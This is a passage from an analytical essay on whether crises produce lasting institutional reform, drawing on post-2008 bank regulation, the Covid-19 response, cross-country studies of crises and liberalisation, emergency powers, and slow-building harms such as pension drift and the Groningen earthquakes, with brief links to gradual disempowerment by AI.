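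Most of the earlier tightening remains. In *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects capital to stay substantially higher than before the crisis, and nobody in the debate proposes returning to 2007 levels. Capital rules have thus behaved like Higgs's ratchet, but in a direction that protects the public.

### The bank failures of 2023

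Congress began to loosen the rules much earlier. In 2018, with votes from both parties, it raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest oversight from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still have imposed tough rules on banks between those two sizes, but in 2019 it loosened its rules for them. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had grown to about $210 billion in assets by the end of 2022. It held long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, including uninsured ones. First Republic, which was larger, failed in May.

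People disagree about how much the loosening mattered. The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 partly blamed it, and estimated that under the old rules Silicon Valley Bank would already have fallen short of its liquidity requirement in December 2022. Bowman puts more weight on supervision. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that supervisors had known about the bank's main weaknesses at least nine months before it failed. They had sent it 54 formal demands for improvement since 2019, but none dealt with those weaknesses. The explanations are compatible, since stricter rules would have helped because supervisors were slow to act on what they knew.

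The aftermath matters more for the argument that crises can make slow institutions fast enough. The guarantee took one weekend, but the stricter capital proposal of July 2023, which regulators defended partly by pointing to these failures, was never adopted. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not reorganise its supervision until October 2026, organising it by five regions instead of twelve districts so that one person answers for each region. Some of the largest bank failures in American history, in a field full of experts and ready proposals, led to an immediate rescue and almost no lasting tightening of regulation. One reason may be that the rescue worked, so most voters never felt any harm.

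### Warnings before Covid-19 and the weeks lost in 2020

Governments had expected a pandemic for years. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza outbreak and concluded that the country was not prepared for a severe one. In 2019 the American health department simulated a new flu virus that killed more than half a million Americans, and participants could not agree on which agency was in charge. Because the danger was known and the response was weak, some scholars classify Covid-19 as a creeping crisis.

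Rich countries lost much of the time they had after the virus appeared. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January. The first American test kits, sent out in early February, were faulty. Other laboratories could have used their own tests instead, but emergency law slowed them down. The Food and Drug Administration ordinarily left laboratories largely free to use tests they had developed themselves, but after an emergency declaration it required them to seek authorisation first, and it did not relax this rule until 29 February.

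President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, roughly half of those in the first wave. This estimate comes from a model and depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour anyway. Even if the true number were much smaller, a week of delay in a fast crisis could still matter more than months of rapid action afterwards.

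### Money in two weeks and a vaccine in eleven months

Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, two weeks after the emergency declaration. It was worth about $2.2 trillion, or a tenth of annual national output, and no senator voted against it. Most adults received $1,200. Unemployed people received an extra $600 a week on top of their state benefits, and small firms could take loans they did not have to repay if they kept their staff.

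Lawmakers wanted the new benefits to replace each person's lost wages, but many state unemployment offices had computers too old to calculate individual amounts, so Congress settled on a flat $600. Economists estimated that about two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned in their jobs. The loans to firms were less well targeted. David Autor and colleagues, in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), estimated that only 23 to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that most of the rest went to owners and shareholders. They noted that other rich countries targeted such aid better because they already had payroll systems capable of it.

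Britain had such a system, because employers had reported wages to the tax authority each time they paid staff since 2013. But it had no scheme to pay employees whose firms had no work for them. On 20 March 2020 the government announced that it would pay 80% of these employees' wages, up to £2,500 a month, and employers could claim from 20 April. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. Germany had used a similar scheme for decades and only had to loosen its conditions. Around six million workers were on it by April 2020.

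Vaccine development is the best-known example of speed in the pandemic. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States followed nine days later. Earlier vaccines had usually taken most of a decade or longer to develop. But work on the Covid-19 vaccine's technology had started well before 2020. Researchers had reported in 2005 how to keep messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Others had learned from the related coronavirus MERS how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

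Governments took on the commercial risk of developing Covid-19 vaccines. The United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion in July 2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and paid other firms to build up production while their trials were still running. The trials kept their usual size, with about 44,000 volunteers in Pfizer's case, but companies overlapped stages that they normally run one after another. Much of the institutional speed of 2020 came from powers created in earlier emergencies. Congress passed the law allowing emergency authorisation of vaccines in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the power to put government orders ahead of others in a factory's queue dated from the Korean War.

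### What ended with the emergency

In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 to $3,000 a year per child, or $3,600 for children under six. It also extended the full amount to families who earned too little to owe income tax, many of whom had previously received less than richer families did. Half of the money arrived in monthly payments between July and December. The share of children in poverty, on the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record.

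Congress had passed the increase in the child tax credit for one year only. The House voted to extend it, but in December 2021 Senator Joe Manchin refused to support the bill, and the evenly divided Senate could not pass it without his vote. Child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, about five million more children than the year before, and to 13.7% in 2023, above its level before the pandemic. The end of the larger credit explains only part of the rise, because one-off payments to households ended at about the same time and prices rose quickly. In 2025 Congress increased the credit to $2,200 but did not restore the full payment to the poorest families.

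Health insurance followed a similar course. During the emergency, Congress gave states extra money for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, on condition that they removed almost nobody from it. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related programme for children rose from about 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in early 2023. When the condition ended that spring, states resumed eligibility checks and removed more than 25 million people over the next year and a half. Most lost coverage because of missing paperwork, without the state establishing that they were ineligible, and some later enrolled again.

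Britain ended its wage scheme in September 2021, and unemployment stayed low. Holding workers in their old jobs indefinitely would have done harm, so the scheme's end does not count against it. Child poverty, by contrast, existed before the pandemic and continued after it. The emergency let Congress treat it effectively for about a year, but the remedy ended because Congress had tied it to the emergency. Even the vaccine effort proved reversible. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

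### A pandemic treaty that countries cannot yet sign

The International Health Regulations, an existing agreement that obliges countries to report dangerous outbreaks, are the one exception to Chatham House's finding that the pandemic changed little internationally. WHO's member states amended them in June 2024 to add a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States.

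The more ambitious project is a new treaty, which member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate. They missed their target of May 2024 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had announced that it would leave WHO. The Agreement covers prevention, research and the supply of medical products, but member states left the hardest question, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to a later annex. Countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until member states finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026), so it is not yet binding.

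Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data and in return get a fair share of the vaccines and treatments that others develop from them. Poorer countries remember that by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten of their people had received a Covid-19 vaccine dose, while rich countries were giving third doses. They want companies that use the data to sign enforceable contracts. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences, which would make it very hard to hold any company to a promise, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

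Member states had planned to finish the annex by May 2026 and then gave themselves up to another year. In September 2026 they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target. That would be more than seven years after WHO declared the emergency, and countries would still have to ratify the agreement.

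### Why money moved faster than rules

The time between a crisis and the response to it varied enormously with the kind of response.

| Measure | Counting from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue law | Lehman's failure | 18 days |
| Capital for banks announced | Lehman's failure | 29 days |
| Financial Stability Board | Lehman's failure | Under 7 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman's failure | 22 months |
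| Half of the Act's rules final | Lehman's failure | Nearly 6 years |
| Last part of Basel III in the United States | Lehman's failure | Over 18 years |
| CARES Act | US emergency declaration | 14 days |
| First authorisation of the Pfizer vaccine | Publication of the genetic sequence | Under 11 months |
| Pandemic Agreement adopted, without its annex | WHO's emergency declaration | Over 5 years |

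The starting points make governments look faster than they were. Counted from the first serious trouble in the mortgage market, in August 2007, the bank rescue took almost 14 months. But the fast measures still took less time than the slow ones, whatever starting point is used.

Emergency spending is quick because it gives something to almost everyone, runs through existing channels and expires on its own, so opponents have little reason to fight it. A permanent rule places a lasting burden on particular firms or countries, which have strong reason to contest each stage, from the bill to the draft rule to the court case. Such a rule also needs details that take more than a week to work out. The Financial Stability Board came faster than the other structural reforms, as one would expect, because it took over an existing forum and could not compel anyone to act.

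Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Institutions did change in bursts in 2008 and 2020, far faster than usual, but mainly through money and executive decisions. The reforms that changed how banks or countries had to behave came after the alarm had faded, at closer to ordinary speed. Premise 3 is less well supported. Some reforms have lasted, above all the higher capital requirements. But the most effective measure against child poverty lasted only one year, Congress and regulators weakened the rules for mid-sized banks within ten years, and in 2025 Congress nearly halved the limit on the consumer bureau's funding.

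Some proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment resemble the Covid-19 payments, and others resemble the reforms after 2008. A government could probably send money to workers within weeks of mass job losses, as the US government did in 2020. Requiring firms and ministries to keep people in charge of important decisions would be slower, as Dodd-Frank was, because regulators would have to settle hundreds of technical details against the wishes of firms that know more than they do. Payments without such requirements would leave people where American families were in December 2021, when further payments depended on one more vote that they could not compel.

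## How often crises lead to reform, and whom the reforms serve

Premise 2 of the reply from crises is that severe problems reliably set off bursts of change. Cases such as the New Deal and the bank rescue of 2008 cannot test it, because they are famous for their reforms. To test it, researchers have to choose crises without regard to whether reform followed.

To measure how often crises lead to reform, researchers have to count the crises that didn't lead to reform and the reforms that happened in quiet years. Suppose that 100 countries suffer a crisis and 20 of them pass a major reform within five years. A historian who studied only those 20 reforms would find a crisis before each one and miss the 80 crises that led to no major reform. And if 20 out of 100 similar countries without a crisis also passed a major reform in those years, the crises made no difference.

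Economists have been making such comparisons for more than twenty years. Most of their studies cover economic crises, and by "reform" they usually mean liberalisation, in which a government loosens its control over prices, trade or banks.

### Extreme inflation and other economic crises

Economists had a theoretical reason to expect crises to help bring about reform. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen argued in 1991 that governments often delay a necessary reform because groups are fighting over who will pay for it. Suppose a budget deficit is driving inflation, and closing it requires new taxes that will cost one group 8 units and the other 2. The group that gives in first pays the 8. If inflation costs each group 1 unit a year, both may hold out for years in the hope of saving 6. If it costs each group 12 units a year, waiting another year costs more than winning would save, so one group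 gives in quickly. On this account, a severe problem can be solved sooner than a moderate one.

Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found this pattern for inflation and for the black market premium, the gap between the official and street prices of foreign currency. Countries where either had reached extreme levels later did better than countries where it had been only moderately high. Chance alone might bring extreme cases back towards the average, but it would not normally carry them past the moderate ones. Easterly and Drazen found nothing similar for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (roughly, a country paying more abroad than it earns there) or falling income per person. Their evidence about what governments did is only indirect, because they measured how economies performed afterwards.

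Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies every year from 1973 to 1996 on six aspects of government financial policy, such as controls on interest rates, state ownership of banks and limits on moving money across borders. Each aspect scored from 0 for full state control to 3 for full liberalisation, so totals could range from 0 to 18. Nothing changed in over 76% of the yearly observations. Large reforms, meaning a rise of at least 3 points in a year, made up about 5%.

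The effect of a crisis depended on its type. In a balance of payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency to pay its bills abroad, the chance of a large reform in a given year was 9.7%, compared with 3.1% otherwise. In a banking crisis, the chance of a large reform fell from 5.5% to 2.6%, and the chance of a reversal rose from 2.3% to 9.5%. Some governments nationalised failing banks, and others offered strong banks a temporary monopoly for taking over weak ones. Recessions and inflation above 50% made both reforms and reversals more likely. All four conditions made governments less likely to leave policy alone, which gives premise 2 some support. But even in a balance of payments crisis, about nine years out of ten passed without a large reform.

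Abiad and Mody attribute the overall trend towards liberalisation mostly to earlier reforms, which created pressure for later ones. Japan developed a government bond market in the 1970s to finance large deficits. Companies then wanted to sell bonds more freely, commercial banks that could not take part in the new market lost business, and the government eventually had to let banks do more. A small reform in an ordinary year may therefore matter more than it seems at the time.

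These results are somewhat uncertain. Neighbouring countries often liberalise together, so 35 economies provide less evidence than 35 unrelated cases would. *The Political Economy of Financial Reform* allowed for this in a re-analysis, and some of the original findings did not hold up.

Political crises seem to matter more for reform than economic ones. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010), in *Crises, What Crises?*, concluded this from data on trade and labour market liberalisation in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. In a 2006 version of the paper, Campos and colleagues had noted that the effects differed between regions and even between measures of crisis, but that political crises mattered more throughout. Campos and Nugent (2011), in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, thought that governments had so far failed to use the global financial crisis to make reforms.

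One plausible explanation is that a political crisis can remove the people who were blocking a reform, while a recession may leave them in office. Abiad and Mody's figures partly fit this. The share of years without any change fell from 78% to 70% in a new leader's first year, but that share rose slightly during coups and periods of martial law, so upheaval alone is not enough to bring reform.

### Weaker governments after financial crises

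Financial crises can also weaken the governments that would have to pass reforms. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, compared politics in 70 countries in the five years before and after each crisis. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' vote share was more than 6 percentage points lower (the average was 56%), and the opposition's was 8 points higher (the average was 37%). This held whether or not the government had been in office when the crisis began. In surveys of about 250,000 people in 60 countries, the share of moderates fell after three of the four types of crisis.

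Mian and colleagues suggest that one reason is the conflict between borrowers and lenders. A lender that could easily write off a loan in good times might go bankrupt by doing so in a crisis, so the two sides move further apart just when borrowers most need relief.

Reforms after these crises were small. On scales from 0 to 1 for seven areas of financial policy, the typical change was much less than 0.1, whereas adopting the first Basel standards on bank capital would move a country by about 0.33 on the scale for bank supervision. It is less clear that weak governments were the cause. In 2012 Mian and colleagues wrote that polarisation led to legislative stalemate, but the abstract of *Resolving Debt Overhang*, as published in 2014, called the evidence for gridlock "less clear-cut". When Mian and colleagues counted large policy changes in either direction, their estimates were too imprecise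 to rule out a sizeable increase in such changes after a crisis.

In *Policies in Hard Times*, Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) extended the test beyond finance and separated democracies from autocracies. They used a record of 306 banking, inflation and debt crises and policy data for 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. Their difference-in-differences method compares how policy changed in countries after a crisis with how it changed elsewhere over the same years. The table shows the estimated effect on each liberalisation score (again from 0 to 1) in the five years from the start of a crisis. An asterisk marks estimates that chance is unlikely to explain.

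| Area of policy | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Trade tariffs | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Payments for trade | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telecoms and electricity | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Securities markets | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Movement of capital | −0.028 | −0.080* |

In democracies, none of the estimates is clearly different from zero. Gokmen and colleagues argue that democratic governments face political instability at home and pressure from the International Monetary Fund to liberalise, and that the combination may produce stop-and-go policy. In autocracies, liberalisation went backwards in four of the seven areas. Gokmen and colleagues think rulers who fear losing power after a crisis protect well-connected businesses from competition.

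### What counts as a crisis, and what counts as reform

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gokmen and colleagues count a year with 20% inflation as a crisis and treat the four years after it as part of the aftermath. Under these broad definitions, 56% of their yearly observations fall in the aftermath of some crisis, whereas the reply from crises is about rare emergencies. Easterly and Drazen saw an effect only at the extremes, and a 2003 study by Hans Pitlik and Steffen Wirth likewise linked severe inflation and growth crises to more liberalisation. All these results could be right if only very severe crises help and broad definitions mix them with many milder ones.

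Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, surveyed this research and questioned how it defines its main terms. In his doctoral thesis, Mahmalat attributes the mixed results partly to the use of fixed thresholds to identify crises, since the same inflation rate may feel like an emergency in one country and normal in another. He also argues that people in a severe crisis can lose confidence in their beliefs about where their interests lie. If so, a crisis might make a reform possible by changing what people want, which an inflation threshold would not detect.

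How these studies define "reform" is a bigger problem for premise 2. On their scales, a government that frees interest rates is reforming, while one that takes over failing banks or limits who may open a bank is reversing reform. Much of the New Deal would count as a reversal. So would a law requiring firms to keep people in charge of important decisions, if the scales covered such laws. These studies therefore mostly test whether crises make governments liberalise, rather than whether crises make them protect people.

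Abiad and Mody's counts bear more directly on the premise because they record movement in both directions. They suggest that economic trouble makes some change more likely, though not reliably, and does not determine its direction.

### The contest over what a crisis means

The direction of reform depends partly on whose account of the crisis prevails. In 2009 the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell introduced the term "crisis exploitation" for the deliberate use of crisis language to change how much support politicians or policies have. Governments and their opponents argue over how serious the event is, who caused it and whether it calls for a new policy. A minister would rather the public blame an accident or an outside attack, while the opposition wants them to blame a failed policy. The disputes over blame and policy can also end differently, as when a minister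 resigns but the policy survives.

The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis in the United States became a contest of this kind. Congress had set up a ten-member commission to establish the causes, and it reported in January 2011. Although all ten members had access to the same evidence, the six appointed by Democrats blamed failures of regulation and reckless management at financial firms. Three of the four Republican appointees put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed government policies that promoted home ownership. The majority's explanation supported closer supervision of banks, while the fourth Republican's supported withdrawing the government from the mortgage market. The Dodd-Frank Act was already law by then, but the argument continued as regulators wrote its rules.

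Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed 428 studies in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* and found that the meaning of "crisis" remains ambiguous and that politics has received limited attention. They distinguish governments that respond to a crisis, whether as a passing disruption or a long-term threat, from governments that rule "by the crisis". Governments of the second kind speed up major changes by presenting the crisis as a failure of the whole system.

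Jelnov and Senkov (2026), in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, mention an example from Russia. After terrorists attacked a school in Beslan in 2004, President Vladimir Putin replaced direct elections for regional leaders with a system in which the president proposed the candidates, although the elections had played no obvious role in the attack.

### Emergency powers and democratic decline

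Many constitutions let a government suspend some of the normal rules in an emergency. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so if the ordinary risk were 4% a year, the risk under an emergency would be 7%, and most emergencies would still end without a decline. The comparison cannot establish that emergency powers caused the declines, because leaders who want more power have a motive to declare emergencies, and a war or an insurgency can weaken a democracy by itself.

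Governments lifted most Covid-19 restrictions after the pandemic, but some misused the crisis. Jelnov and Senkov describe how Viktor Orbán gained the power to rule Hungary by decree while journalists faced prison for spreading "misleading information". In Morocco and Egypt, limits on public gatherings helped the authorities suppress dissent.

Citizens often cannot tell whether an emergency justifies the powers a leader demands. Jelnov and Senkov model this problem with a leader and an opposition, who know whether the emergency is real, and a citizen, who does not. A well-meaning leader restricts freedoms only in a real emergency, but a would-be dictator always wants to restrict them and, if nobody stops him, keeps power for good. The opposition can call a protest, which does it some harm and succeeds only if the citizen joins. An ordinary opposition takes that harm into account, but a radical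 one protests against every restriction.

Where would-be dictators are rare, the outcome depends on whether the citizen knows that the opposition is not radical. If so, a protest proves that the leader is a would-be dictator, and the citizen joins it, so even a would-be dictator doesn't invent emergencies. If the opposition might be radical, a protest doesn't prove this about the leader, so the citizen stays home and a would-be dictator is free to act.

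Where would-be dictators are common, a radical opposition can prevent dictatorship. The citizen joins every protest, and if the opposition is likely enough to be radical, no leader risks imposing restrictions, even in a real emergency that requires them.

The model has not been tested statistically, though Jelnov and Senkov apply it to events in Russia and Ukraine. It also implies that even an honest opposition that the citizen trusts cannot stop a would-be dictator who waits for a real emergency from getting his powers and keeping them. Citizens might find an emergency involving AI particularly hard to judge, because companies and security agencies would hold much of the evidence.

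### Friedman and Klein

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought economists like him should develop alternative policies and keep them available until politicians needed them. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the journalist Naomi Klein argued that this process is an assault on democracy, because governments and their business allies use the confusion after a coup, a war or a natural disaster to impose free-market policies that voters would otherwise reject.

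Chile is one of Klein's main examples. Economists who had trained at the University of Chicago, where Friedman taught, drafted a programme of privatisation and free trade before the military coup of September 1973. The regime carried out much of it from 1975, when inflation was still hundreds of per cent a year. By then the regime had closed Congress and killed or imprisoned thousands of opponents. The plan was ready in advance, as Friedman recommended, but Chileans had no chance to vote on it.

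The New Orleans school reforms are harder to judge. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Louisiana took over most of the city's public schools, and independent organisations gradually came to run nearly all of them. More than 7,000 school employees lost their jobs. Friedman wrote at the time that the disaster was also an opportunity to reform the schools radically. Later research led by the economist Douglas Harris found large improvements in test results, which supports Friedman's view of the policy. Klein's complaint still applies, however, because many residents were living elsewhere when legislators approved the takeover.

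Friedman and Klein largely agree that a crisis loosens the usual constraints and gives people with a finished plan an opening to use, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows. They disagree about who controls the opening. Friedman focused on ideas that compete until events discredit the existing policy, while Klein focused on the people with enough power to choose among those ideas.

Both also argued from selected cases, and the cross-country studies count against the strong form of each claim. Abiad and Mody found that much liberalisation grew out of earlier liberalisation, so change does not come "only" from crises. Klein's account suggests that crises push autocracies towards free markets, but Gokmen and colleagues found the opposite on average.

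Her suspicion about who benefits has more support. Gokmen and colleagues interpret autocrats' moves away from markets as a response to powerful businesses that wanted protection. Mian and colleagues concluded in 2012 that American creditors had used the political system more effectively than debtors after 2008, protecting themselves through bailouts. A few large banks can organise far more easily than millions of people with mortgages.

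Reforms sometimes help debtors. Mian and colleagues list twelve cases between 1978 and 2002 in which a country weakened creditors' legal rights, making it easier for borrowers to escape debts they could not pay. Most were in established democracies, often after a severe financial crisis, and they include Sweden and Finland after the banking crisis of the early 1990s. Only eight reforms strengthened creditors' rights, and six of those were in countries moving away from communism. Twelve cases in 25 years is few, and many things besides the crises may have contributed. Swedish and Finnish borrowers could also vote against a government that ignored them, a threat that gradual disempowerment would make less effective.

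## Harms that build up slowly

Economists can count banking panics and bursts of inflation because each has a date. Other harms build up over decades with no such date, such as coal smoke fouling a city's air every winter or a pension law covering a smaller share of workers each year. Premise 2 of the reply from crises, that severe problems reliably set off bursts of change, is hardest to defend for these harms. Some led to strong laws within a few years of a trigger, but experts have warned about others for half a century and the response has been only partial.

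### What makes a crisis creeping

Political scientists usually use "crisis" to mean a widely recognised threat that needs an urgent response under great uncertainty. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes another kind, the creeping crisis. It threatens values or systems that a society depends on, and it develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and authorities only partly address it.

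A threat may grow slowly, speed up, stall or shrink for a while. It may also start somewhere its eventual victims never look, as when trouble with American mortgages weakened the euro. Boin and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on industrial accidents, where the complexity of a system hides small faults from the people who run it. Such a crisis has no clear starting date and often no clear end.

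The smaller events should serve as warnings, but officials can usually manage each one separately. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021), a book of case studies, gives the example of a near miss at a busy airport. Investigators blame an inattentive controller, and the airport goes on handling too many planes. A competent response can thus create "a false sense of closure".

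Attention varies between groups as well as over time. In the United States, AIDS killed people for years before politicians would talk about it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Such neglect is rarely due to ignorance. In every case in their book, Boin and colleagues found a network of experts who understood the threat. But careful scientists attach wide margins of uncertainty to their forecasts, and such forecasts seldom alarm anyone.

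The response falls short partly because there is often no agency responsible for the problem, and a politician who takes it on risks being asked why nobody acted sooner. The hardest obstacle to overcome is that societies depend on whatever causes the harm. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, for instance, but people without clean water rely on cheap antibiotics to stay healthy.

Every creeping crisis is a failure of response under this definition, so a fair test of premise 2 must also include gradual harms that governments did deal with.

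### Neither an ordinary risk nor an emergency

Governments employ people to manage risks and people to manage emergencies, and slow threats tend to be handled by neither. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, explain this by sorting threats by uncertainty and urgency. An ordinary risk, such as a fire in a factory, is neither very uncertain nor urgent. Inspectors know roughly how likely it is and can write rules to prevent it. A flood in progress is both uncertain and urgent, so emergency teams take over. A creeping crisis is uncertain but not urgent. Risk managers cannot calculate its probability, and emergency managers don't take it on because nothing has happened yet.

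Boin and colleagues also try to distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty or congested roads, which are familiar and unlikely to alarm a whole society. This distinction is hard to maintain. In 2020 they listed inequality as a chronic problem, but a year later they included growing inequality among the threats that governments were failing to treat as crises.

In 2001 Paul 't Hart and Arjen Boin distinguished fast-burning from slow-burning crises by how suddenly they start and how quickly they end. In *Europe's Fast- and Slow-burning Crises*, Seabrooke and Tsingou (2018) pay more attention to how people perceive a crisis, comparing crises by intensity (their political and emotional weight) and tempo (the speed at which policy failures pass between authorities and the public). A bank bailout is fast-burning, and people demand immediate action. Declining access to health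 care is slow-burning even though people care about it. Politicians avoid the cost of a remedy that might take several elections to show benefits, and the public gradually changes its expectations about how to live.

Those changing expectations make a trigger less likely. Patients who have come to see a six-month wait for treatment as normal have no particular reason to protest this month. A fast-moving crisis does not always get a response either. Seabrooke and Tsingou cite youth unemployment, which had severe and immediate effects but which European governments struggled to answer together.

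### Four ways rules change without a crisis

Institutions can also change a great deal without anyone declaring a crisis. Streeck and Thelen (2005) sorted such gradual changes into types in *Beyond Continuity*, a collection of studies of rich democracies. In the introduction, they criticize other researchers for understating how much was changing, or for treating every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going.

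Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* opens with the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats, but no government did. Instead, governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 it had become a defender of civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen describe four modes of gradual change, and the table gives one of their examples of each.

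| Mode | What happens to the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly | Market institutions in China erode state-controlled ones as more people move over to them |
| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones | European conservatives add voluntary pensions to public schemes that they cannot abolish |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world has changed | Japan's ruling party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, which helped it stay in power |
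| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people use them for a new purpose | New leaders turned the YMCA from a religious mission into a community organisation |

Institutions are more likely to change through drift and layering when opponents have many ways to block a change, because neither requires anyone to alter the old rule. A veto can protect a law against repeal but can't keep it effective when circumstances change, because that takes a new law, which the other side can veto. The vetoes that delay new protections therefore also let old ones decay.

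Gradual change can also strengthen protection. When the US Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, it created a commission against job discrimination but deliberately kept it weak. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases. According to Mahoney and Thelen, the courts read the law so broadly that the country ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Much of that change came through ordinary casework after the Act passed.

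### Losing protection under an unchanged law

By the late 1990s most researchers agreed that welfare states were surviving attempts to cut them, because cuts hurt organised groups and bring only small gains to everyone else. The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the idea of drift to question this consensus. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he accepts that most American programmes had survived but finds that they covered a declining share of the risks people faced. He calls this "risk privatization", because families increasingly had to bear those risks alone.

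Suppose an insurance law covers 80 of every 100 workers, and each year two covered workers move into jobs outside it. After 20 years the law covers 40, although legislators have repealed none of it and the loss in any single year was too small to make the news.

Much of the American system is open to this kind of loss because employers provide it. After adjustment for taxes, private benefits that the government subsidised and regulated made up more than a third of American social spending in 1995. An employer can reduce them without a vote in Congress. Hacker's first example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which set minimum standards for employer pensions and insured those that paid a fixed monthly sum for life. That law did have a trigger in 1963, when the carmaker Studebaker closed its Indiana plant and thousands of workers lost most or all of their promised pensions.

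Employers later moved to 401(k) savings plans, in which workers bear the risk that their investments do badly or that they outlive their money. The share of private-sector workers with a traditional pension fell from 38% in 1980 to 20% in 2008. The insurance remained in force throughout but covered a shrinking part of the workforce.

Hacker grants that some drift is inadvertent and that a welfare state need not adapt to every new risk. But he argues that much drift is political, because opponents of a programme can weaken it by blocking updates. In his example, private health coverage was shrinking, and business interests and conservatives blocked Clinton's plan to make up for it. Researchers who looked only for changes in the law treated this defeat as a "nonevent", though it mattered greatly to people whose employers had stopped insuring them. Congress reversed some of this drift only 16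 years later.

The pattern extends beyond pensions and the United States. *Jacob Hacker* (2006), a Crooked Timber review of Hacker's later book *The Great Risk Shift*, notes that expectations of stable employment had nearly disappeared and that part-time and temporary work had grown. In *Dismantling the Health Care State?*, Hacker (2004) compared health policy in five rich countries and found that large reforms had surprisingly modest effects, while major shifts often happened without them ("reform without change and change without reform"). In *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) warns that the American left trusts too much in the durability of programmes such as Social Security because they are so hard to abolish.

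### Three decades of earthquakes in Groningen

Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen caused more than a thousand earthquakes. Alexander Verdoes and Arjen Boin describe the case in the 2021 book by Boin and colleagues. Prospectors found one of the world's largest gas fields there in 1959, and NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began extraction in 1963. At their peak in the 1980s, gas revenues supplied about 18% of the state's income.

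The first light tremors came in 1976, and ministers later blamed vibrations like these on fighter jets breaking the sound barrier. In December 1986 an earthquake of magnitude 2.8 struck near a smaller gas field in the neighbouring province. A local geographer, Van der Sluis, argued that extraction was the cause, and NAM suggested that he was an ignorant geography teacher. An official investigation confirmed the link in 1993 but concluded that earthquakes could not exceed magnitude 3.3. An earthquake of magnitude 3.4 followed in 1997. Experts raised their estimate of the maximum to 3.8 and later to 3.9. In 2007 NAM extended its plans for the field from 2040 to 2068.

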